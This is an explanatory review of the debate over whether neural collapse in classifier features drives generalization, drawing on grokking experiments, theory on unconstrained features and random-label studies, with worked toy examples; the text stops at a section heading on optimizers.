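# Is neural collapse necessary for generalization? The evidence from grokking and from experiments that suppress or encourage collapse

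## What neural collapse, generalization and grokking are

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears late in the training of neural networks that sort inputs into classes. A network that classifies pictures, for example, turns each picture into a list of numbers just before assigning it a class. If training continues long after the network classifies all its training pictures correctly, the lists for the cat pictures become nearly identical to one another, and so do the lists for the truck pictures. These clusters of lists, one for each class, also spread out into a symmetrical arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They credited it with improving the network's performance on new data, and researchers have disagreed about that ever since.

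### The last layer of a classifier

A neural network classifier consists of a feature extractor and a linear classifier. The feature extractor h contains nearly all of the layers and maps an input x to a feature vector h(x), which is the output of the penultimate layer. The linear classifier has a weight vector w_k and a number b_k for each of the K classes, and it computes the score ⟨w_k, h(x)⟩ + b_k for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, so the feature extractor has to map inputs from different classes to features that flat boundaries can separate.

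Training adjusts both parts together. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates how a loss changes with each weight on a small batch of examples, then changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. That probability never quite reaches one, so the loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly.

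Papyan and colleagues call this stretch the terminal phase of training. It begins at the epoch (one pass through the training set) when the training error first reaches zero. In practice, they put the start at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because mislabelled images sometimes prevent a perfect fit. They trained three well-known architectures on seven image datasets for 300 or 350 epochs each and measured the penultimate-layer features throughout.

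### The four properties

Write μ_k for the average feature vector of the training examples in class k, and μ_G for the average over all classes. Subtracting μ_G from μ_k gives the centred class mean. As training went on, Papyan and colleagues saw four things happen:

- NC1, variability collapse: h(x) approaches μ_k for every training example x of class k.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF): the lengths ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two centred class means approaches −1/(K−1).
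- NC3, self-duality: the weight vectors w_k line up with the centred class means, up to a common scale.
- NC4, nearest class centre: the class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean lies closest to h(x).

In a simplex ETF with two classes, the centred class means point in opposite directions. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle around the origin, and with four they sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the cosine between any two means is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. If K vectors of length one have the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. Centred class means of equal length sum to zero, so c = −1/(K−1). A squared length cannot be negative, so c cannot be any smaller, and the simplex ETF therefore spreads K vectors of equal length as far apart as possible.

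Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly and the last layer is the best linear classifier for the features it receives, meaning the one with the least squared error or the widest margin. Much of the later argument about generalization therefore concerns NC1, the tightening of the clusters.

### Measuring collapse on a toy example

NC1 is also the name of a number, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance:

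NC1 = (average of ‖h(x) − μ_k‖² over examples) / (average of ‖μ_k − μ_G‖² over classes)

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and each example has only two features. When the network first fits its training set, the two examples of A are at (3, 1) and (1, −1), and the two examples of B are at (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the global mean is (0, 0). The squared distance from every example to its class mean is 1² + 1² = 2, and from each class mean to the global mean it is 4, so NC1 is 2/4 = 0.5. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature already gets all four examples right.

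After further training, the examples of A sit at (2.1, 0.1) and (1.9, −0.1), and those of B at (−1.9, 0.1) and (−2.1, −0.1). The class means have not moved, but the within-class variance has dropped to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so NC1 is 0.02/4 = 0.005, a hundredth of what it was. Training accuracy is still 100%. Fitting the data and collapsing the features are therefore separate events, although collapse usually follows soon after the fit.

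Papyan and colleagues used a slightly different formula, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, where Σ_W and Σ_B are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices and † marks a pseudo-inverse. It counts scatter only along directions in which the class means differ. On the toy features it gives 0.125 before collapse and 0.00125 after, a quarter of the simple ratio both times. NC1 values from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Two other measures, NCC (which divides by the distances between pairs of class means) and RNC1 (which divides by the largest feature length), matter for particular grokking experiments.

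Nobody has a principled threshold for how low NC1 must fall before a network counts as collapsed. The definition concerns a limit of endless training, and Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* that in real runs the measures level off at small values above zero. Some researchers pick a working threshold. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) used 0.01 for most networks and 0.05 for shallow ones and those with smooth activation functions, which tended to level off above 0.01. Rupa also trained a network for 600 epochs on cross-entropy alone. It classified every training example correctly from epoch 10 onwards, but its NC1 never fell below 0.076.

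### Collapse on training data and on new data

Everything so far describes the training examples. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that much of the literature did not specify whether "collapse" referred to the training set or to unseen data, and they defined the two separately. Train collapse means that the features of all training examples in a class converge to one point. Test collapse concerns new examples from the same source. In its weak form, the features of every new example converge to one of the K points, possibly the wrong one. In its strong form, they converge to the point for the example's most probable class.

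The strong form is too strict. Hui and colleagues require collapse at every training-set size, so a network trained on ten examples would have to yield the best possible classifier. Experimenters can instead measure the degree of test collapse by computing the same variance ratio on unseen examples.

The toy network can misclassify new examples even after its training features have collapsed. Suppose it receives four new examples, and the two from A land at (3, 0) and (−1, 0), while the two from B land at (−3, 0) and (−1, 0). One of the four is on the wrong side of the boundary.

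| Examples | Within-class variance | Between-class variance | NC1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, when first fitted | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Training, after further training | 0.02 | 4 | 0.005 | 100% |
| New, after further training | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.11 | 75% |

Real networks show the same kind of gap, though here too the lack of a threshold for collapse makes the results hard to interpret. Hui and colleagues reported the test variance of one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and read it as a failure to collapse. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, noticed that this variance was about as low as the training variance of a larger network on ImageNet.

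### Two meanings of generalization

Generalization is performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. The simplest measure is test accuracy, the share of unseen examples that the network classifies correctly. Theoretical work more often uses the generalization gap, which *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) defines as the expected loss on the whole distribution minus the average loss on the training set.

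A network can have a small generalization gap and still be inaccurate. An untrained network guesses equally badly on old and new examples, so its gap is close to zero and its accuracy is at chance. Loss also depends on the network's confidence, while accuracy doesn't. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and some other class more, the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.9. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, but both cases count as one mistake when measuring accuracy. A network that grows more confident in its errors can therefore have a rising test loss while its test accuracy stays the same or even improves. So for each experiment, it matters whether "generalizes" refers to accuracy or to the gap.

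### Weight decay, coupled and decoupled

One setting of the training procedure turns up in nearly every experiment on collapse and on grokking. Weight decay is a steady pull of all the weights toward zero, which keeps them from growing large. There are two ways to apply it. Coupled weight decay, also called L2 regularization, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, so that the pull becomes part of the gradient. Decoupled weight decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction at every step:

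- coupled: new weight = θ − α(g + λ′θ)
- decoupled: new weight = (1 − λ)θ − αg

Here θ is the weight, g is the gradient of the loss, α is the learning rate, and λ and λ′ set the strength of the pull. For plain SGD, the two rules are identical when λ′ = λ/α.

Coupled and decoupled decay are no longer identical under Adam, a popular optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) pointed out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that with coupled decay, Adam divides the pull toward zero along with the gradient. If two weights are equal in size but one has gradients of around 10 and the other around 0.1, coupled decay pulls on the first roughly a hundred times more weakly than on the second, while decoupled decay pulls on both equally. Loshchilov and Hutter called the decoupled version AdamW.

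The choice between Adam and AdamW affects how far collapse goes. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, NC1 ended at 0.04 with Adam and at 0.20 with AdamW. The AdamW figure was still 97% below its starting value, so the clusters did tighten, but Zhao and colleagues conclude from NC1 and other measures that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. This makes grokking harder to use as evidence, since many grokking experiments use AdamW.

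### Grokking

In ordinary training, test accuracy is already high by the time the network has fitted its training set, and it rises little in the terminal phase. Across the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture that Papyan and colleagues tested, the median gain in test accuracy between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch was 0.35 percentage points. In a typical case, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 went from 88.72% to 89.44%. Because so much happens in the same few epochs, it is hard to tell which changes depend on which.

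In grokking, these events happen at different times. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. In their best-known run the task was division modulo 97, in which every answer is one of the 97 whole numbers from 0 to 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or order. It trained on half of the table and was tested on the other half. This is a classification problem with 97 classes, so class means and within-class variance are defined just as they are for image classification.

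Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. Loss on the held-out half rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it began to fall, so the usual practice of stopping when this loss rises would have ended the run long before the network generalized.

The delay depends on how much data the network has. Power and colleagues found that it typically occurred when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and test curves were closer together. On another of their tasks, combining permutations of five objects, the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, and reducing that share by one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%.

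Adding weight decay cut the data needed for generalization by more than half compared with most other changes they tried, and most of their experiments used AdamW with strong weight decay. For the well-known division run, however, they used Adam with no weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. Grokking is therefore possible without weight decay, though decay may make it happen sooner.

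Other researchers have since produced similar delays outside arithmetic. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) produced one by training a small network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with initial weights eight times larger than usual. After 100,000 steps, its training accuracy was 100% and its test accuracy was 88%. "Grokking" in this broader sense covers any run in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training set, even if test accuracy never reaches 100%.

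Grokking runs are useful for studying neural collapse because they have a long middle stretch in which the network has fitted the training set but still fails on new data. If the training features already form tight clusters during that stretch, then tight clusters are not sufficient for generalization. If test accuracy rises while the clusters are still loose, then tight clusters are not necessary for it. The result is harder to interpret if both change at about the same time. Han and colleagues, who use grokking for this purpose, warn that such a coincidence does not establish a cause, because both changes may depend on something else.

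### The question

Collapse is necessary for generalization if no network generalizes without it, and sufficient if every network that has it generalizes. Both claims are false if they cover every possible network. Hui and colleagues observe that one can build two networks that make identical decisions, only one of which is collapsed, and a network with perfect collapse on its training data that answers at random on new data. The claims are worth testing only for networks that ordinary training produces. Collapse could also cause generalization without being necessary for it, as a match can cause a fire although many fires start without one.

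The question is how the clustering of training features relates to success on new data in networks that people actually train. Clustering may cause that success, so that a network does better because its clusters tighten. It may even be required, so that a network kept from clustering would fail. Or it may only accompany success, because long training produces it anyway, while another property causes the success, such as the flatness of the solution (how little the loss changes when the weights shift slightly).

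## The case that collapse helps networks generalize

A new photograph of a cat never produces exactly the same features as the training photographs. But if the training cats form a tight cluster far from every other class, the new cat can land some way off and still be closest to the right cluster. This is the intuition behind the view that neural collapse helps networks generalize. Its supporters need evidence that networks generalize better while they collapse, and a reason to expect new examples to land near clusters that formed around the training examples.

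### Accuracy and robustness after zero training error

Papyan and colleagues supplied the first evidence. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the thousand kinds of object in ImageNet. For each pairing of architecture and dataset, they tried 25 learning rates, or ten on ImageNet, for a total of 480 networks, and kept the learning rate with the best test accuracy at the last epoch. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from the first epoch with zero training error to the last epoch.

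| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, by 0.50 percentage points on average. Most of the gains were small. The DenseNet on CIFAR-10 gained 0.05 points, or five more correct images out of 10,000. Without STL-10, a dataset with few labelled images, the average gain would be 0.24 points. The clusters kept tightening even in the three pairings where accuracy fell.

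The gain in robustness was clearer. For each pairing, Papyan and colleagues took 100 test images and used the DeepFool algorithm to look for the smallest change to each image that made the network switch its answer. They divided the size of that change by the size of the image, measuring both from their pixel values. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this ratio rose by 0.025 in the median pairing and by 0.245 on average, so a few pairings must have improved much more than the rest. Most of the run's improvement in robustness came after training error reached zero.

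Networks tend to improve during the same epochs in which they collapse, but this does not show that collapse causes the improvement. The loss also keeps falling over those epochs, and the weights keep changing. Papyan and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at two points in every run, which can raise accuracy by itself. They also chose the initial learning rate that did best at the last epoch, which slightly favors the later epochs in the comparison. And they had no comparison networks that trained equally long without collapsing.

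### Why the geometry should help

Papyan and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. In their model, K class means can be placed anywhere within distance one of the origin. Each example's feature vector is its class mean plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction, and a linear classifier predicts the class from that vector. When the noise is small, the error rate shrinks roughly like exp(−β/σ²), where β is one-eighth of the squared distance between the two closest means. They proved that β cannot exceed K/(4(K−1)) and that only a simplex ETF reaches this maximum.

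With ten classes, the maximum is 0.278. Means at right angles to one another already reach 0.25, so a simplex ETF adds little. Reducing the noise matters far more. At σ² = 0.05, the error rate with a simplex ETF is about exp(−5.6), or 0.4%. Halving the variance lowers it to exp(−11.1), or about 0.0015%. So if collapse helps, it probably does so mainly through NC1.

In this model, training examples and new examples come from the same noisy clusters. But in real networks, as in the toy network, the scatter of the training examples can vanish while the scatter of new examples stays large. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) stated in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* that collapse helps the classifier to generalize "if the feature map h generalizes". The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that the feature map generalizes.

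### From training examples to new examples and new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, offered such a reason. They measured collapse for two classes i and j at a time:

V = (Var_i + Var_j) / (2‖μ_i − μ_j‖²)

Here Var_i is the average squared distance between the features of class i and their mean. (NCC is built from the same ratio, summed over all pairs of classes.) For the toy network of the previous section, V on the training examples is 0.125 when the network first fits them and drops to 0.00125 after further training.

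Galanti and colleagues then proved, with high probability over the choice of training examples, that

V on new examples ≤ (V on training examples + B) × (1 + A)²

A is the error in estimating the two class means from a limited sample, relative to the distance between the means. B is a similar term that also includes the error in estimating the average squared length of the features. Both typically shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples per class. So with enough data and well-separated classes, if the training features have collapsed, the features of new examples have nearly collapsed too. The toy network has only two training examples per class, so A and B can be large, and V on its new examples is 0.28.

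For their second result, which concerns classes the network has never seen, Galanti and colleagues treated each class as a data point. If the training classes and the new classes are drawn at random from one large pool, and the network keeps all classes some minimum distance apart, then V on the new classes exceeds V on the training classes by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√l, where l is the number of training classes.

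A low V in turn limits the error. Suppose the network gets n labelled examples of each of k new classes and assigns every further example to the class with the nearest mean. The expected error is then at most 16(k−1)V(1 + 1/n). With five classes and five examples of each, this bound is 76.8V, which is below 100% only if V is below 0.013. At V = 0.001, it guarantees an expected error under 8%. Galanti and colleagues get a much stronger guarantee for Gaussian features.

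To test this, they trained networks on up to 60 classes from four image collections and tried them on classes held back from training. As training went on, V fell for the training examples, for new examples of the same classes, and for the held-back classes. Networks trained on more classes had a lower V on the held-back classes and learned them better from a few examples.

These experiments also show that train collapse can be a misleading guide to generalization. The networks that trained on more classes had a higher V on their own training classes, because those tasks were harder, but they did better on new classes. Training longest wasn't best either. On Mini-ImageNet, with five labelled examples per new class, accuracy was 72.4% when Galanti and colleagues averaged over epochs 90 to 100. It was 74.7% when they used the network from whichever of the first 60 epochs did best on new examples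 of the training classes, which they did to avoid overfitting late in the run. In these comparisons, success went with low variance on new data, which low variance on the training data did not always predict.

Learning new classes is also a different task from classifying new examples of old ones, and only the second counts as generalization as defined earlier. The relevant part of the argument is therefore the bound that links V on training examples to V on new examples of the same classes.

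A follow-up by Galanti and colleagues, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), also uses a weaker property, that most examples lie closer to the mean of their own class than to that of any other. Features can have this property even when their clusters are fairly loose, so low error doesn't by itself require V to approach zero.

### An explanation of grokking

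Sakamoto and Sato made the most complete case that collapse helps networks generalize. They used three linked theorems to explain the delay in grokking.

Their error bound uses the variance of features over the whole population of possible examples, seen and unseen. They first divide every feature vector by the length of the longest one, so that all lengths are at most one and stretching the features makes no difference. Take one class and one rival class. Let v be the population variance of the class around its mean, and let a be the distance from that mean to the boundary with the rival, with the mean on the correct side. The network can only mistake an example for the rival if the example strays from its class mean by at least a in the direction of the boundary. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often that happens:

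probability of error ≤ v/(v + a²) = 1/(1 + a²/v)

With more than two classes, Sakamoto and Sato add up this bound over all the rivals and then average over the classes.

Suppose a = 0.5. At v = 0.25, the two-class bound is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which is no better than guessing. At v = 0.025, it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. The table also gives the bound for ten classes when every mean lies 0.5 from each of its nine boundaries. For two classes, it adds the actual error if the features are Gaussian and all their scatter is perpendicular to the boundary.

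| Population variance v | Bound, two classes | Bound, ten classes | Actual error, two Gaussian classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.5 (no information) | 0.16 |
| 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.0008 |
| 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.09 | practically 0 |

The bound is conservative because it covers every possible cluster shape, but it still guarantees fewer errors when the population clusters are tighter, provided that the class means are on the correct side.

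Nobody can measure the population variance directly, so Sakamoto and Sato next bound the gap between it and the training-set variance. With n training examples in a class, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n, multiplied by a factor that depends on the sizes of the weights in every layer. If the gap is small, RNC1, the training-set version of v averaged over classes, can approximate the population variance.

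Their last theorem concerns timing. Let η be the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Sakamoto and Sato prove that

- the training loss is small after about 1/η steps;
- RNC1 is small after about 1/(λη) steps.

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, those come to 1,000 steps and 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, the second figure drops to 10,000. Weak weight decay therefore leaves a long period when the network has fitted its training set but its clusters may still be loose. Sakamoto and Sato identify that period with the delay in grokking, and in their grokking runs RNC1 fell at about the same time as test accuracy rose.

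The slow time scale comes from a proof by Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*. They consider networks that end in two linear layers. Once such a network fits its training data closely, all the training cats get nearly the same scores. Any remaining scatter in their features must then lie in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. The toy classifier, for example, uses only the first feature, so scatter in the second feature doesn't change its scores.

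Weight decay gradually removes this leftover scatter by balancing the last two weight matrices, so that W_LᵀW_L nearly equals W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ, where W_L is the last matrix and W_{L−1} the one before it. When the two are balanced, the earlier layer produces features only in directions that the last layer uses, so it no longer produces the scatter that the last layer ignores. The imbalance decays at a rate set by λη, which is why collapse can take much longer than fitting.

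### Where the explanation is weak

The error bound nearly restates what it is meant to explain. If the features of unseen cats cluster tightly around a mean on the cat side of every boundary, the network recognizes unseen cats almost by definition. The explanation has to come from the other two theorems, which are supposed to show that training produces such clusters on unseen data.

The bound on the gap between training and population variance is too loose to guarantee collapse on new data for ordinary datasets. The scaled features have length at most one, so the population variance can never exceed one, and a bound on the gap is informative only if it is below one. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class and 784 pixels per image. For a dataset of that size, even with the most favourable weights possible, the constants in Sakamoto and Sato's proof give a bound of at least 29. Ten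 million images per class would not bring it below one. Bounds that rely on the sizes of the weights are often this loose, and the true gap may well be small. However, the evidence that train collapse carries over to new data is then experimental, and the theorem adds little to it.

The bound also ignores the direction of the scatter. Suppose the boundary between two classes is the line where the first feature is zero, and the unseen examples of one class lie at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Their mean is (0.5, 0), so a = 0.5 and v = 0.25, and the bound allows an error of 50%. The actual error is zero, because all the scatter is parallel to the boundary. If further training moved both examples to (0.5, 0), the bound would drop from 50% to 0%, but the predictions would stay the same.

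In the proof by Jacot and colleagues, fitting the training data already limits the scatter that affects the scores. The slow phase then balances the weights, which removes parallel scatter of this kind, to which the last layer is insensitive. So the late drop in RNC1 that the timing theorem guarantees can tighten the error bound without correcting any mistakes. For test accuracy to rise, the features of unseen examples have to move relative to the decision boundary. Sakamoto and Sato did observe this on MNIST, where the distances of unseen digits from the boundary became less spread out as accuracy improved. Their theorems don't explain why it happened at that point in training.

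The error bound is an upper limit on the error, so it shows that low variance, with correctly placed means, is sufficient for good accuracy, but not that it is necessary. A network with high variance can also be accurate, as in the same example, where the two points at (0.5, ±0.5) are classified correctly.

The timing theorem gives only an upper bound on when RNC1 becomes small, so RNC1 could become small much sooner, and only experiments can show whether the long delay occurs. The theorem also assumes squared loss, plain gradient descent with coupled weight decay, a smooth activation function and a first layer at least as wide as the number of training examples. Sakamoto and Sato's main grokking experiment instead used AdamW as the optimizer and ReLU, which is not smooth, as the activation function. The theorem does not guarantee collapse without weight decay (λ = 0), yet Power and colleagues'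 best-known network grokked without weight decay. Sakamoto and Sato leave the question of collapse without weight decay to future work.

### Proofs about unconstrained features

A large body of theory proves that collapse is optimal, but this does not necessarily show that collapse is good for the network. Most of this theory uses the unconstrained features model, which Mixon and colleagues introduced in 2020. The model drops the input and every layer except the final linear classifier. It treats the feature vector of each training example as a free variable, which the optimizer can set to any value.

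In such a model, collapse is optimal if there is a penalty on the squared length of the features. When two examples of the same class have different feature vectors, replacing both vectors with their average lowers the penalty. It can't raise the total loss on the two examples, because the usual losses are convex in the features. In the toy network, the two training examples of class A start at (3, 1) and (1, −1), with squared lengths of 10 and 2. Moving both to (2, 0) reduces their total squared length from 12 to 8. Any arrangement in which two examples of a class differ can therefore be improved, so at the optimum all examples of a class have the same feature vector.

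No unseen example appears anywhere in this argument. Mixon and colleagues acknowledge that the features in their model exist only for the training set, so that it has "no hope of generalizing to a test set". The argument doesn't depend on the labels making sense either. If someone shuffled the labels of all the training pictures, each example would still be a free vector with a label attached, and collapse would still be optimal, although a network could learn nothing useful from such data. (Experiments with real networks on random labels belong to the case that collapse is a by-product.)

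Later papers strengthened these results. Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved that with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, every global optimum of the model is collapsed. Zhou and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results for squared loss. Súkeník and colleagues (2023) extended the model to several layers for two classes. In 2024, they found that with more classes the optimum of the multi-layer model still has NC1 but lacks the simplex ETF, because weight decay favours solutions that use fewer dimensions. All of these results concern the training objective. As Kothapalli explains in his review, the model disconnects the features from the earlier layers and from the input, so it can't be used to distinguish a network that has learned something general from one that has memorized its examples.

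### Proofs about networks with real inputs

Two more recent papers include the input in their analysis. Jacot and colleagues gave the first proof that gradient descent leads to NC1 in a deep network analyzed from raw input to output. Their theorem requires a close fit to the training data, balanced final layers and weights of limited size, and they show that training with weight decay produces these conditions in networks with a wide first layer. This makes collapse a predictable result of ordinary training, which helps Sakamoto and Sato's argument. But the theorem covers only the training examples, and it is equally consistent with the view that collapse is a by-product of optimization.

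Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved a result about test error for a three-layer network with an infinitely wide first layer, trained on squared loss. They first showed that NC1 holds approximately wherever the training loss and its gradient are both small. Training usually ends at such points, which helps explain why collapse is so common.

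They then considered data in which a flat boundary in the raw input space separates each class from all the others by some margin. On such data, their training procedure leads to both NC1 and a test error that shrinks roughly as log(n)/√n, where n is the number of training examples. This proves that collapse and good generalization can occur together in a network that learns its features from data.

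Wu and Mondelli's proof does not show that either collapse or low test error causes the other. They train in two stages, first finding the best features for a fixed last layer, then training all the layers together. Their bound on the test error holds from the start of the second stage, while NC1 is guaranteed only after some later time. They derive the bound from how complex a function the network can represent, without using how tightly the features cluster. The data are also unusually easy, since a linear classifier could separate the classes using the raw input.

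### Whether anyone claims that collapse is necessary

Han and colleagues call it a "common conjecture" that neural collapse is necessary for generalization, and they attribute the conjecture to Mixon and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Súkeník and colleagues (2023). In their literature review, they cite the same four papers for a different result, that collapse is optimal in the unconstrained features model. That result cannot support the conjecture, because generalization isn't defined in a model without unseen examples.

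Mixon and colleagues say that if the features generalize, collapse helps the classifier generalize too. They assume the hard part, which is that the features generalize, and claim only that collapse is helpful, not that it is necessary. Jacot and colleagues summarize the other three papers as results about the unconstrained features model and, in that summary, mention no claim about what generalization requires.

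Supporters of collapse have generally made weaker claims than necessity. Papyan and colleagues wrote that convergence to the collapsed structure "aids" performance on new data, and hypothesized that the benefits of training past a perfect fit come from collapse. Galanti and colleagues called collapse a compelling explanation for success at learning new classes. A recent survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), describes it as a structure that "can improve generalization". Sakamoto and Sato make the strongest claim, that the fall in within-class variance is "actually responsible for the emergence of generalization in grokking", but this concerns the cause of generalization in only one kind of training run.

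Showing that collapse is not necessary for generalization would therefore not refute most of these claims. To test them, experimenters have to change how far a network collapses, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether its performance on new data changes.

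## The case that collapse is a by-product of optimization

On the second view, the clusters tighten because doing so minimizes the training loss, whether or not the network has learned anything that applies to new data. Hui and colleagues make this case most directly. They call neural collapse "primarily an optimization phenomenon" and suspect that it has limited relevance to generalization.

The theory of unconstrained features supports the first half of this view. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) analyzed a model with cross-entropy loss, weight decay and more feature dimensions than classes. They proved that the best solutions are collapsed and that the loss has no other local minima. At every other point where the slope is zero, some direction leads downhill. An optimizer that can escape those points therefore ends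 in collapse, whether or not the labels make sense.

### Tight clusters on the training set, loose ones on new data

Strong test collapse, in which every new example converges to the point for its most probable class, is unrealistic for a real network. The weak form allows new examples to converge to the wrong point, but the network must still map an endless variety of pictures to exactly K points. Hui and colleagues show how to build such a network by adding layers that replace a trained network's features with a code for the class it predicts, but they don't expect ordinary training to produce one.

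To check, they trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 SGD steps each, until the training loss was close to zero. They computed NC1 on the training images and on the test images. For the weak form, they used a clustering algorithm to choose K centres among the test features and measured how far each test image lay from its nearest centre. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training ratio fell towards zero, while both test ratios levelled off well above it. For every other pairing of dataset and network, the clusters were also much looser on the test images than on the training images. The contrast is one of degree, though, because the training ratio did not become negligible for the VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

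Hui and colleagues then varied the amount of training data, from 12,500 to 50,000 images for CIFAR-10, and stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.000001. The networks trained on more data generalized better and had tighter clusters on the test images, but looser clusters on the training images. This doesn't show that train collapse harms generalization, because a smaller training set is also easier to fit. Hui and colleagues expect that the training ratio would reach zero at every size if training continued indefinitely.

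The same experiment is also consistent with the bound by Galanti, György and Hutter, as Kothapalli points out in defending it. Under the bound, variance on new data approaches variance on the training data as the number of examples grows. Hui and colleagues instead keep the training set fixed and train for longer.

Low variance on test images goes with high test accuracy, but this is nearly automatic. Kothapalli compared V, the variance measure in that bound, with the accuracy of assigning each image to the nearest class mean. A fully connected network on CIFAR-10 had a V of about 0.5 and an accuracy of about 60% on test images. Earlier in training, it had roughly the same V and accuracy on its training images, before it fitted them. A convolutional network with about 85% test accuracy had a V of about 0.25. As Hui and colleagues point out, widely scattered features produce erratic predictions,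 so a network has to reduce the scatter on new data to improve on it.

### A collapsed network that gets every new example wrong

A simple counterexample to the claim that collapse is sufficient for generalization uses single numbers as inputs. Positive numbers belong to class A and negative numbers to class B. The training examples are 1 and 3 for A, and −1 and −3 for B. The feature extractor maps both A examples to +1 and both B examples to −1, and the classifier predicts A whenever the feature is positive. Training accuracy is 100% and within-class variance is zero. The two class means point in opposite directions, so they also form a simplex ETF.

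None of this restricts what the feature extractor does with numbers outside the training set. Suppose it maps all the remaining positive numbers to −1 and all the remaining negative numbers to +1. Each new example then lands exactly on the wrong cluster, so accuracy on new data is 0%. A ReLU network can approximate this function arbitrarily closely, with a narrow spike in its output at each training example.

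In a milder version, the feature extractor maps only a fraction q of the new examples in each class to the wrong cluster. For the new examples, the class means are then 1 − 2q and −(1 − 2q), and NC1 is 1/(1 − 2q)² − 1.

| Share sent to the wrong cluster | Accuracy on new examples | NC1, training examples | NC1, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 75% | 0 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 0 | infinite |
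| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Every row satisfies weak test collapse perfectly, since each new example lies exactly on one of the two points. NC1 on new examples measures scatter around those examples' own class means, so it rises when a class is split between the clusters but returns to zero when every example is misclassified. A low value therefore has to be read together with accuracy.

### Random labels

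Ordinary training would not produce that network, but when the labels are random, it does produce collapsed networks that can't generalize. Mixon and colleagues observed collapse on random labels. Zhu and colleagues later replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, then trained ResNet-18s and four-layer fully connected networks of several widths. The networks that were wide enough fitted all the random labels, and their features collapsed. Narrower networks made more training errors and collapsed less.

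If each label is an independent random choice among ten classes, nothing in a picture predicts its label, so the expected accuracy on new pictures is 10% whatever the network computes. Collapse in these runs depended on how well the network could fit its training set.

Networks trained on random labels do differ in other ways from those trained on real labels. Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, trained one convolutional network on each kind of label and compared their margins, which measure how clearly a network favours the correct class. The network trained on random labels had smaller margins and performed at chance on new data. Full collapse would give all training examples about the same margin, but the margins were still far from equal after 200 epochs, so neither network had completely collapsed.

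### Three optimizers, similar collapse, different accuracy

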